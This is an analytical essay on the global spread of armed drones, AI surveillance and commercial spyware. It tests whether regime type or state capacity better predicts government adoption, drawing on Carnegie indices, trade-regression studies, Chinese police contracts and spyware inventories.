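Drone Wars UK leaves out drones that destroy themselves when they hit their target, and these have spread even faster. CNAS dates serious international interest in loitering munitions to Azerbaijan's success with them in 2020. Iran has since exported large numbers of one-way drones to Russia and has also supplied Hezbollah and the Houthis. Smaller versions are available with little help from arms exporters. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos note in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025) that commercial drones cost from a few hundred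 to a few thousand dollars, and that rebels in Myanmar build their own with 3D printers and parts from Chinese hobby models. By 2023, 40 states were using drones in conflict, up from 16 in 2018. The number of non-state groups that had launched a drone attack rose from six to 91.

If a rebel group working from a cave can adopt a technology, state capacity and regime type are of little use in predicting which governments will have it. Suppliers also have less control over who gets it. Export rules written for large aircraft and missiles cover only some armed drones, and SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that no dedicated, binding agreement governs them.

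Large numbers of drones are harder to get. In early 2025, Ukraine was reportedly losing about 10,000 drones a month and said it would build up to 4 million that year. At that rate of loss, an army that bought 5,000 and could not replace them would run out in about two weeks. Sustaining such a war takes factories, a steady supply of parts and a procurement system that can keep up with losses, or an ally that will provide them.

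## What does the spread of facial recognition and other AI surveillance show?

More governments have AI surveillance than armed drones. A government's politics is a poor predictor of whether it has AI surveillance, but a better predictor of when it buys the technology and from which country. There is less evidence on state capacity, because researchers have mostly measured size or wealth instead.

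AI surveillance is software that helps the authorities watch people and interpret what they see. Facial recognition compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. Safe-city systems link thousands of cameras and other sensors across a city. Smart policing uses data to guide patrols, investigations and sometimes sentencing. These are all narrow systems rather than frontier AI.

### The 2019 index

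The Carnegie Endowment published one of the first worldwide counts, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019). It used news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries, and found that at least 75 of them (43%) were using AI surveillance. Sixty-four had facial recognition, 56 had safe-city systems and 52 had smart policing. Most of the sources date from 2017 to 2019, so the index is out of date. It is still useful for studying why some countries adopted the technology before others, because more than half of the countries had apparently not adopted it yet.

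| Group of countries | Share using AI surveillance in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 51% |
| Electoral democracies | 41% |
| Electoral autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |
| Top 50 military spenders | 80% |
| The other 126 countries | 28% |

The last two rows come from Feldstein's finding that 40 of the top 50 military spenders used AI surveillance, which leaves 35 users among the other 126 countries. The adoption rate is therefore 52 percentage points higher among the top 50 military spenders than among the rest, while it is only 14 points higher among advanced democracies than among closed autocracies.

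The 52-point gap is weak evidence for state capacity, because total military spending mostly reflects size and threat. Large countries are also more likely to appear in the index, because it counts a whole country as a user if one city has a facial recognition system. Suppose every city in the world has a 5% chance of buying a system, however well its country is run. A country with five cities then has a 23% chance of appearing in the index (1 − 0.95⁵), and a country with 50 cities has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That difference is larger than the 52-point gap, even though capacity plays no part in it. Large countries also get more press coverage, so researchers are more likely to find out what their police have bought.

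The comparison between regimes has similar problems. Advanced democracies tend to be rich, and their newspapers and public records make purchases easier to find. Feldstein notes that governments often hide their surveillance capabilities, and he left out several countries, including the autocracies Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, because the evidence was suggestive but too thin to verify. So the democracies' lead may be smaller than it looks, or may not exist. Even so, it's hard to argue from these figures that AI surveillance was mainly a tool of dictatorships. In France, Marseille had hired the Chinese company ZTE to help build a network of nearly a thousand cameras, and Huawei, also Chinese, had given the town of Valenciennes a surveillance system as a showcase.

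The best hint that capacity matters comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer than a quarter of countries used AI surveillance. Feldstein thinks the likely reason is technological underdevelopment, since the region had 18 of the 20 countries with the lowest internet use. But sellers can partly make up for a government's low capacity. Chinese companies often offered soft loans with their technology, and Feldstein says countries like Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not otherwise have obtained it.

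Governments also had many sellers to choose from. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, so at least 20 of the 75 users had bought from both. In the 2010s, a government that could not get armed drones from the United States had few other suppliers besides China. But if one company refuses to sell a government facial recognition, it can try another, which may be why regime type made so little difference to who had the technology.

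### The 2022 update and the problem of unused cameras

Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* found that 97 of 179 countries used AI surveillance, and 78 of those used facial recognition in public places. Part of the increase from the earlier total of 75 countries comes from changes in what the index counts, because the update added social media monitoring and left out automated border gates at airports.

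*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) found AI surveillance in 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. There were about as many democracies as autocracies at the time, so roughly 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies had it. Feldstein also classed 67 countries as "swing states", meaning weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. Of these, 44 (66%) had AI surveillance, compared with 53 of the other 112 countries (47%). Armed drones showed the opposite pattern early on, when mixed regimes were the least likely to pursue them. But Feldstein chose the 67 partly on his own judgement, so the comparison is loose.

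Some adopters got little from what they bought. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A smart city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years of legal and logistical trouble. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". He suggests that weak capacity, a lack of expertise and systems that don't work together may explain these results.

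That would fit adoption-capacity theory, but neither edition of the index can be used to test it, because both record only whether a country has AI surveillance. Feldstein deliberately did not score the level of use. So little was known about how governments used the technology that he thought any score would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias.

### What countries import

A fairer comparison of regimes would account for the size of their economies. Beraja, Kao and colleagues attempted this in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, using data on international sales. They confirmed 313 deals in the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index, then looked for other deals by the companies named there and by 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. The 2025 version of their study has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136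 importing ones. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

These deals are an imperfect measure of adoption by security agencies. Some buyers were private companies, though the economists point out that many such sales are subcontracts for governments. Countries that make their own surveillance technology may also import little of it, so a study of imports could miss most of what the Chinese police use.

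The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies. Strong democracies, defined as countries scoring at least 7 on the Polity scale, averaged 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But the typical strong democracy has an economy about three times as large, so it would probably have more deals whatever its politics. A few heavy importers also raise the democracies' average, since the standard deviation in that group is 32 deals.

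To adjust for size, Beraja and colleagues ran a regression that looks at one technology and one pair of countries at a time. The outcome is 1 if the exporter sells that technology to the importer, and 0 if it doesn't:

*trade* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃(*A* × *S*) + controls + error

Here *A* is 1 if the importer is an autocracy or weak democracy. *S* is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI and 0 if it is one of a set of other frontier products, such as robotic and genomic equipment. The controls include the size of the two economies and the distance between them.

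The estimate for *b*₁ is −0.038. Autocracies and weak democracies are thus 3.8 percentage points less likely than similar strong democracies to import an ordinary frontier technology from a given country. The estimate for *b*₃ is +0.033, which means that this gap is 3.3 points smaller for surveillance AI. The gap for surveillance AI itself is the sum of the two:

−3.8 + 3.3 = −0.5 percentage points

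So among countries with economies of similar size, regime type makes almost no difference to whether they import surveillance AI from a given country. Beraja and colleagues write in their abstract that autocracies and weak democracies "are more likely to import surveillance AI", but this is true only relative to how much other frontier technology they import. In an earlier, 2023 version, they made the narrower claim that these governments are more likely to import it from China, and the evidence for that is better.

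Even the relative shift of 3.3 points may arise mostly because sales of surveillance AI are much rarer than sales of the other technologies, which makes any gap in them small in percentage points. In the invented example below, autocracies and weak democracies are one-tenth less likely than strong democracies to import either kind of technology.

| | Other frontier technology | Surveillance AI |
|---|---|---|
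| Strong democracies | 40% of pairs trade | 4% of pairs trade |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 36% of pairs trade | 3.6% of pairs trade |
| Gap | −4 points | −0.4 points |

The regression would show a 3.6-point shift towards surveillance AI, although these governments have no special preference for it. The invented gaps are close to the real ones. The real rate of trade in surveillance AI is also low. The 100 largest economies form 9,900 exporter-importer pairs and made 1,488 deals with each other, so at most 15% of pairs traded. The actual share is lower because many pairs made several deals.

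### China's customers

Politics is more clearly linked to the choice of supplier. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with China, about 26% of their total, and 0.8 with the United States. Strong democracies averaged 1.6 deals with China, 9% of their total, and 2.4 with the United States.

Beraja and colleagues repeated the regression for China's exports alone. The shift towards autocracies and weak democracies was +0.222, or 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.103. This can't be the same arithmetical effect, because China was almost equally likely to sell other frontier technologies to both groups, so the gap for surveillance AI itself is also about 22 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points. The equivalent figure for American exports was −0.015, with a standard error of 0.077, so there was no sign of a shift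 towards either group.

The economists then replaced regime type with 167 other economic, political and social characteristics of importers, one at a time, such as whether a country has an above-average labour force or energy output. Some of these were also associated with large differences in imports from China, but the association with regime type was among the strongest. Chinese aid was not associated with more imports of surveillance AI, and controlling for aid barely changed the result for regime type.

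This is some of the best evidence that politics predicts where governments get their technology, but it doesn't test politics against state capacity. The regression adjusts for the total size of an importer's economy but not for income per head or the quality of administration. Strong democracies tend to be richer and better run than other countries with equally large economies. They may buy less from China because they can afford other suppliers or have capable companies at home. Beraja and colleagues found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those with less domestic investment in AI were more likely to import surveillance AI from China. Testing the variables one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because regime type could be a proxy for several of them.

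The dividing line also puts weak democracies and dictatorships in the same group. If weak democracies are the most eager buyers, as Feldstein's swing states might suggest, the 22-point gap would be weak evidence about dictatorships.

Sellers' own restrictions seem to explain little of the difference between Chinese and American exports. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had restricted sales: IBM to certain regimes, Microsoft to police departments and Google to all governments. The first of these bans came in 2018. Beraja and colleagues found that American exports leaned towards strong democracies by 23 points in deals up to 2017, but hardly at all over the whole period. If the bans had caused the American pattern, the lean should have grown stronger after they began.

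### Buying during unrest

Governments may have a stronger motive to buy surveillance when people are protesting. To test this, Beraja and colleagues compared each country with itself over time. They measured unrest with a database that uses software to pick out protests, threats, violence and similar events from news reports. In autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more unrest was associated with a chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year that was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Imports did not rise in the years before the unrest, so these governments don't seem to have been buying in anticipation of it. In strong democracies, imports from China did not rise with unrest.

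This is better evidence of motive than a comparison between countries, but the standard errors are large. The simplest estimate is 0.073 with a standard error of 0.041, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The result becomes significant only when the model allows each country its own trend.

They also conclude that governments facing unrest turn to Chinese technology in particular, because they found no significant rise in imports from the United States. But the estimated change in those imports was positive, and so imprecise that a large rise is possible. It is therefore unclear where else these governments buy the technology during unrest.

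Like imports of Chinese surveillance AI, imports of Chinese weapons rose with unrest, while Chinese construction and investment did not. Election quality fell furthest in the autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Beraja and colleagues think both the imports and the decline could result from a government's decision to tighten its control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. If so, whether a government is tightening control may predict its purchases better than its regime type does.

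### Why another study reached a different answer

Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the two exporters. They combined data from Carnegie, Stanford University and the World Bank to estimate how each characteristic of a country changes the odds of different outcomes. They found that regime type drives American AI exports but not Chinese ones. The United States sells to a smaller group of wealthy countries, and income per head and military spending were two of the strongest predictors of who buys from it. China sells to a wider range of countries, rich and poor, democratic and autocratic, and the study found no robust pattern among them.

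Both studies take some of their data from Feldstein's work at Carnegie, and this overlap helps to explain their disagreement. Beraja and colleagues reran their analysis using only the deals from Feldstein's sources.

| Shift towards autocracies and weak democracies | All deals | Deals from Feldstein's sources only |
|---|---|---|
| China's exports | +0.222 (standard error 0.103) | +0.166 (0.099) |
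| American exports | −0.015 (0.077) | −0.198 (0.105) |

The right-hand column looks much more like Unver and Ertan's findings. American exports lean towards strong democracies by about 20 points, and the Chinese lean is smaller and no longer statistically significant at the usual level. The extra deals that Beraja and colleagues found through company websites made the American lean disappear and the Chinese one clearer. So part of the disagreement is about which deals each team could see. (The Chinese figures in the right-hand column need some caution, because the paper prints exactly the same ones for deals up to 2017. One of the two sets may be a copying error.)

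The estimate of +0.166 is not significant, but it is compatible with a Chinese lean of more than 30 points as well as with none. Unver and Ertan report that regime type does not drive Chinese exports, but the data may be too sparse to show a lean that exists.

The two teams also asked different questions. Beraja and colleagues measured whether China's sales of surveillance AI lean towards less democratic countries more than its sales of other technology do. Unver and Ertan didn't make this comparison. They asked what predicts AI imports from each exporter, and covered a broader range of AI products. They also considered income per head, which Beraja and colleagues left out of their regressions. If China sells mainly to poorer countries, and poorer countries are less often strong democracies, including income will shift some of the apparent effect of politics to poverty.

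Unver and Ertan say that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, but two other counts find the opposite. Feldstein's 2019 index lists Chinese companies in 63 countries and American ones in 32, and Beraja and colleagues count 83 importers for China and 57 for the United States. The counts may differ because they define surveillance technology differently.

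China probably sells surveillance AI disproportionately to less democratic governments, but nobody has established how much of this is due to their politics and how much to their income. Buyers of American surveillance AI are mostly rich, which also makes it difficult to separate the effect of wealth from that of democracy. Despite both patterns, governments of all kinds acquire the technology.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

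Comparisons between countries leave many possible explanations open. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) ruled out many of them by studying local police within China. The local governments they studied all answer to the same ruling party and can buy from the same Chinese companies, but they face different amounts of unrest.

The economists, the same four who wrote the trade study, went through nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched them with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition technology and found about 28,000 contracts with police and other public security agencies. They then compared these purchases with 9,267 local protests, demands and threats recorded in news reports. The unit of analysis was a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, in a given quarter of a year:

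*purchases next quarter* = *β* × *unrest this quarter* + prefecture effects + quarter effects + controls + error

The prefecture effects remove lasting differences between places, such as some cities always being richer or more restless than others. The quarter effects remove nationwide changes, such as a new national policy or a fall in camera prices. The remaining variation shows whether police buy more than usual after more unrest than usual.

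One standard deviation more unrest was followed by about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter. That is, about 18 extra incidents led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts in a typical prefecture, which signed 1.7 per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then returned towards normal.

Local wealth does not explain this. The estimate stayed between 0.196 and 0.205 whether the economists adjusted for local economic output, population, government revenue or the amount of AI the police already had. Revenue is a standard measure of capacity, so this is a rare case where the effect of motive remains strong after adjusting for something close to capacity. The result doesn't show that capacity is unimportant, because prefectures with more revenue may well buy more in general, and the prefecture effects would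 remove most of that difference.

Something else might still cause both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder and rain partly determine whether people join a protest, particularly on days with unrest elsewhere in the country, but thunder gives the police no obvious reason to order software. Using only the variation in unrest that weather could predict, they estimated a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. However, the method involves some random choices, and the median result across 100 repetitions was 0.24, closer to the original estimate. The evidence that unrest caused the purchases is strong with either estimate.

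The police also changed how they worked. After unrest, they bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images that facial recognition needs. Agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their recruits took skilled desk jobs. These changes are evidence that the police integrated the technology into their work, which indexes of who owns AI surveillance can't show. The systems also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that normally leads to unrest led to less of it where the police had accumulated more facial recognition, while AI bought by other parts of local government had no such effect.

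Chinese companies that won a police contract after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. The Chinese government's fear of protest thus helped create some of the suppliers that other governments now buy from, including governments that do not fear protest themselves.

The study is strong evidence that the wish to control unrest leads police to adopt AI. It can't show that only autocracies respond this way, because it covers no democracies. The trade study allows a partial comparison. Strong democracies did not import more from China in years of unrest, but they could have bought from domestic companies instead. Police in democracies do use facial recognition on crowds. Feldstein notes that American police departments relied heavily on it to identify participants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

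### Now almost every country has it

Newer surveys suggest that facial recognition will soon be too common for simple counts of users to show differences between countries. In 2021, the trade news site Biometric Update reported that, according to the consumer technology website Comparitech, about 70% of the world's police forces had access to facial recognition. Most of the countries whose police lacked access were in Africa, and Belgium was the only country to have banned the technology. The latest edition of Comparitech's *Facial recognition around the world* found evidence of facial recognition in all but three of the 100 countries it covers. It suggests that those three probably lack the money or the technology.

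Comparitech is a commercial site, and its survey includes uses outside policing, so 97% is not the adoption rate for security agencies. In both editions, very few governments seem to have refused facial recognition on principle, and most of the others that lack it are poor. Resources therefore predict which countries lack it better than politics does. But when 97 out of 100 countries have a technology, guessing that every country has it will be right 97% of the time, so no measure of capacity or politics can improve the prediction much.

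The remaining differences are in how much governments use the technology, and some democracies use it extensively. London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition, which checks passing faces against a watchlist, 231 times in a year and scanned around 4 million faces, according to INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations. Britain's first permanent facial recognition cameras went live in Croydon, south London, in October 2025, before Parliament had passed any law specifically on the technology.

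The number of scans measures how routinely police use facial recognition rather than what it achieves. Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, reports that 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026 led to 44 arrests, or about one per 39,000 scans. Police in Essex made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in 2024 and 2025, or about one per 19,000. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition cameras at a protest for the first time.

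British voters have done little to hold back police use of facial recognition. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, cites a 2025 government survey in which 64% of the public supported it and 11% opposed it. The argument that democracies will adopt surveillance more slowly depends on voters objecting to it, and in Britain most apparently don't. Britain is also a rich country with a capable administration, so its example can't show whether state capacity or political values better predict adoption. Testing that would require figures on scans, deployments or police staffing from a range of countries, including well-run autocracies and badly run democracies.

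## What do government purchases of spyware show?

Autocracies have bought spyware at a higher rate than democracies, but the gap is modest, and unrecorded purchases could explain a lot of it. Counting purchases can also miss adoption by very capable states, because the governments that are best at breaking into phones can do it without buying spyware.

### What the companies sell

Commercial spyware lets a government remotely break into someone's phone or computer. The operator can then read messages, copy files, and turn on the microphone and camera. Installing the spyware requires an exploit, which is code that uses a security flaw. Cheaper methods work only if the target clicks a link or opens a file, while the most expensive ones, called zero-click, don't require the target to do anything. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

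Digital forensics tools do a similar job on phones that the police already hold. An officer connects the phone to a device from a company such as Cellebrite, which is also Israeli. The device can get past the lock and copy the phone's contents, sometimes including deleted files.

Finding exploits takes rare skills, and spyware companies must keep finding new ones because phone makers keep fixing the flaws. But governments that buy spyware don't need those skills. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, explain that the companies also supply training and updates, which lets many countries acquire tools they would otherwise struggle to get. The CIA bought Pegasus for Djibouti during the first Trump administration, and Djibouti used it for at least a year.

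### Who buys

Feldstein and Kot found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Forty-four were autocracies and 30 were democracies, so they concluded that autocracies are "far likelier" to buy. The table shows these counts as shares of V-Dem's totals for each regime type at the end of 2025.

| V-Dem class | Buyers | Countries in the class | Share that bought |
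|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 14 | 31 | 45% |
| Electoral democracies | 16 | 56 | 29% |
| Electoral autocracies | 31 | 57 | 54% |
| Closed autocracies | 13 | 35 | 37% |
| All democracies | 30 | 87 | 34% |
| All autocracies | 44 | 92 | 48% |

Autocracies were therefore about 1.4 times as likely as democracies to buy spyware. The counts of autocracies and democracies date from nearly three years after the inventory ends, but there were also about 90 of each in 2022, and using those counts would make the ratio about 1.5. "Far likelier" is a strong description of either ratio.

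Purchases also don't rise steadily as countries become less democratic. Liberal democracies bought at a higher rate than closed autocracies, although three more buyers among the closed autocracies would erase that difference. Electoral autocracies bought at the highest rate, possibly because their rulers still face opposition parties and independent journalists, and so have more people to spy on than rulers who have already jailed or exiled their critics. Uganda's government, for example, used spyware against opposition leaders and the media.

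Only six of the 74 governments that bought spyware are in countries the World Bank classifies as low-income: Ethiopia, Madagascar, Rwanda, Sudan, Togo and Uganda. About a quarter of low-income countries bought it, compared with 44% of the rest. By contrast, the poorest countries were over-represented among recent buyers of armed drones. Price probably isn't the whole reason for the difference, since the $30 million that Estonia put down for Pegasus would have paid for only about two of Croatia's Turkish drones. Governments fighting insurgents may want drones more, or more spyware may go undetected in poor countries because fewer people there check phones for it.

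### How many purchases are missing?

Feldstein and Kot could only count purchases that somebody had uncovered. Purchases are often discovered when researchers, such as those at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examine the phone of a targeted journalist or activist. A government that spies on journalists is therefore more likely to be caught than one that uses the same software on drug traffickers. Autocracies probably spy on journalists more, so the count probably exaggerates their lead over democracies in spyware purchases.

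*Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026) reports a recent round of warnings to iPhone users, but victims' locations don't show which governments bought the spyware. Spyware works across borders, so a victim's own government may have had nothing to do with the attack.

A European Parliament inquiry found that at least 14 EU countries had acquired Pegasus, but the inventory's country table links only seven of them to NSO Group. The missing buyers are all democracies, because Hungary, the only EU member that V-Dem counts as an autocracy, is already among the seven. Adding seven democracies would change the table's count of NSO customers from 20 autocracies and 11 democracies to 20 and 18.

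Some of those seven may already count as buyers because they bought from another company, but at least one must be missing from the inventory altogether. If all seven are missing, adding them would raise the share of democracies that bought from 34% to 43%, close to the 48% for autocracies. But no comparable inquiry has examined purchases by Gulf monarchies or Central Asian governments, so the inventory probably misses some autocracies too.

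A leak allows a fairer comparison because it reveals a company's customers whether or not they abused the product. In 2015, hackers stole 400 gigabytes of data from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, including customer invoices. The inventory links 30 governments to the company, 19 autocracies and 11 democracies, a wider gap than in the inventory as a whole. At the company's height, its products were used in 41 countries, so about 11 are missing from the inventory, and nearly all of those would have to be democracies to close the gap. This is the best evidence in the inventory that the autocracies' lead is real, though it comes from one company's customers more than a decade ago.

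Mixing spyware with forensics causes a different problem. More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought phone extraction tools, and use them even in shoplifting and graffiti cases. Yet Britain, France and Japan don't appear in the inventory, and it is hard to believe that none of their police forces owns such a tool. A complete list of forensics buyers might include almost every country, which would make it as uninformative as the latest counts of facial recognition users.

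But the mixture doesn't explain the gap between regimes. Five of the 74 governments appear only as customers of forensics companies: Argentina, Belarus, Botswana, Hong Kong and Myanmar. Without them, the count is 41 autocracies to 28 democracies, almost exactly the same ratio as before.

British intelligence estimates that more countries have bought spyware than the inventory lists. Its 2023 figure was at least 80, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024). By April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the number with access to spyware and similar tools at about 100, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). If there are 100 buyers, at least 26 are missing from the inventory. If half of those 26 were autocracies and half were democracies, 62% of autocracies and 49% of democracies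 would be buyers. The gap would disappear only if about 19 of the 26 were democracies. The comparison is rough because the newer estimate may include governments that make their own tools.

### Why capable states may buy less

Feldstein and Kot left out hacking that governments do with their own staff, because it is secret and hard to study. The US National Security Agency and Israeli military intelligence both have units for it, and China and Russia have equivalents. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a 2026 brief on middlemen in the spyware market, says that many states buy hacking tools partly because they have limited ability to make their own.

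Purchases could therefore be most common among states with moderate capacity. In the invented example below, each group has 100 governments, 60 of which want to be able to hack phones.

| State capacity | Build their own tools | Buy tools | Can hack phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Middling | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| High | 45 | 15 | 60 |

High-capacity states are three times as likely as low-capacity ones to be able to hack phones, but less likely to buy the tools. A researcher who looked only at purchases would conclude that capacity makes little difference, or even that it discourages adoption. If most high-capacity states are democracies and most middling ones are autocracies, purchase data alone would also make autocracies seem keener on hacking phones, even if both want the ability equally.

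Governments that can build their own spyware sometimes buy it too. Israel has some of the world's best military hackers, but its police reportedly used Pegasus. Germany's federal police also bought it. A police force may not be allowed to use an intelligence agency's tools, or the agency may not want to risk exposing them in court. Liberal democracies also bought spyware at a higher rate than electoral democracies, although they tend to be better run. So capacity probably has two opposite effects, giving governments the money and staff to use spyware while reducing their need to buy it. We can't tell from the purchase counts which effect is larger.

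### American policy changed while capacity held steady

American agencies had as much money and technical skill in 2021 as in 2026, but the government's attitude to commercial spyware changed twice in that time. The FBI tested Pegasus in late 2020 and the first half of 2021. In November 2021 the Commerce Department made it difficult for American companies to do business with NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, by putting them on its Entity List, and NSO came close to bankruptcy.

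In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware if it posed a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. Agencies could still buy from companies that could persuade officials they were safe. Later that year the Commerce Department added four companies from the Intellexa group, which makes the Predator spyware, to the Entity List. In 2024 the United States sanctioned people connected to Intellexa.

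The first public test of the order was a $2 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed in September 2024 with Paragon Solutions, the Israeli-founded maker of the spyware Graphite. The Biden administration stopped work on the contract the next month to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration let work resume in August 2025. By then an American private equity firm, AE Industrial Partners, had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice.

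It is unclear what ICE has done with the software. The government closed out the contract in January 2026, but on 1 April ICE's acting director told Congress that he had approved such tools for the agency's investigations branch. *Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response*, published by Lee's office, describes his reply as an acknowledgement that investigators were using a "specific tool". In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign made spyware*. In a July letter published by the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026), Senator Gary Peters asked how many times ICE had used Graphite and on whom, and complained that staff had been requesting information since December without a substantive answer. Even in a democracy with active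 oversight, the public can confirm that an agency bought spyware without being able to confirm whether it uses it routinely.

The Trump administration has relaxed other restrictions too. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from the sanctions list. Office of Senator Bennet (2026) released a letter objecting that the Treasury had given the responsible Senate committee no justification. NSO Group was still on the Entity List in May 2026, but it had appointed a former Trump ambassador to Israel as chairman and was lobbying to be removed. Its earlier approaches to the Biden administration had failed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump*.

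The American case is good evidence that political decisions can change what agencies buy even when capacity stays the same. It is weaker evidence about values, because Biden's officials were also worried about foreign governments hacking American officials' phones. Regime type would have predicted very little of what happened, because V-Dem classed the United States as a liberal democracy when the FBI tested Pegasus, when Biden restricted spyware and when ICE first signed with Paragon. The 2023 order remained in place after Biden left office, and ICE says it complies with the order, so the later change was largely in how officials applied the rules.

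American restraint on spyware never extended to phone forensics. ICE agreed to a $35.5 million deal with Cellebrite in 2019 and spent nearly all of it. Neal (2026), in *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*, reports that the new five-year contract is worth up to $96 million. An agency that gave up spyware could still read the phones of people it had detained, so the restrictions limited American police less than they might seem to.

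The restrictions did not stop American investors either. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) tracks 561 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware market up to 2024. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in a year, about three times as many as in any other country. In early 2025 an American company invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List since 2021. REDLattice now plans to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that REDLattice and Paragon had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June, up 29%.

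### Israel's licences

Fifty-six of the 74 governments in the inventory bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. Under a 2007 law, Israeli companies need a defence ministry licence to export hacking tools, so the ministry has had a lot of influence over who gets them. But its influence is smaller than the figure of 56 suggests, because some of the connected companies, such as those in the Intellexa group, operate from Europe.

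Israel's decisions on spyware exports have followed its foreign policy more than its customers' politics. It let Estonia buy Pegasus in 2018 but later stopped Estonia from using it on Russian targets, and it blocked a sale to Ukraine. Officials reportedly feared a confrontation with Russia, whose forces were then in Syria, near Israel's border. Israel kept Bangladesh off its list of approved countries because it worried that the technology would reach Pakistan. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates became NSO customers. Israel exempted EU members from the individual human rights assessments it required of other applicants.

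Israel refused or restricted spyware exports to some democracies and approved them for some very repressive autocracies. In the drone market of the 2010s, by contrast, a strict American supplier and a lenient Chinese one helped to create a gap in drone ownership between democracies and autocracies. Israel's decisions make regime type a worse predictor of who has spyware, but they don't explain why autocracies buy more of it.

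Governments could also work around a refusal from Israel. Bangladesh bought Israeli-made surveillance technology in 2018 through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought more from Passitora, an Intellexa company in Cyprus, through a broker registered in the British Virgin Islands. A member of the European Parliament found that each time Israel tightened its rules, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, especially Cyprus.

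Between 2015 and 2017, EU governments approved 96% of applications to export surveillance technology, granting at least 317 and rejecting 14. They have since become stricter. In 2019 they approved 35% of applications for the surveillance products on their control list, granting 44 licences and refusing 81.

### Resellers and control after the sale

Resellers help explain why so many purchases stay hidden. Graham and colleagues identified ten companies that resold or brokered spyware in Mexico alone. These companies had sold Pegasus to the Mexican government under misleading contracts that hid the product and its maker. None of the ten appeared in the researchers' first dataset a year earlier, although some had been operating since at least 2011.

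Middlemen also raise prices. People in the industry told the Atlantic Council that each broker typically adds 10% to 15% to the price of an exploit. A buyer who goes through three brokers would pay 33% to 52% more than the original price. One reseller charged Poland's anti-corruption bureau nearly $1.5 million on top of the price of Pegasus. The Atlantic Council argues that these markups make the best tools too expensive for smaller states and agencies, which may be another reason so few poor countries appear in the inventory.

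Governments with little money have cheaper options. A hacking group based in Pakistan, for example, downloaded free spyware from the code-sharing site GitHub, modified it slightly and used it against officials and activists. Such tools are much less capable than Pegasus, but export licensing cannot stop governments from downloading them.

When one supplier fails, others replace it. The German company FinFisher closed in 2022 after police raids, and Hacking Team never recovered from its leak, but many of their customers had moved on to NSO and its rivals. Britain and France are leading the Pall Mall Process, talks on common guidelines for the spyware trade. Starks reports that the talks were nearing final negotiations in October 2026.

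How much control a supplier keeps after a sale depends on the product. Paragon cancelled its two contracts with Italy's intelligence services in 2025, after allegations that they had misused its Graphite spyware. Sandvik (2026), in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, notes that the company says it has no technical means of detecting misuse or disabling a customer's system. The company also says the system stops being effective after about 12 hours without updates, so a government cannot use it effectively for long after losing its contract. Forensics tools can be harder to withdraw. Citizen Lab found that Russia had used Cellebrite's technology on an activist's phone after Cellebrite cut Russia off.

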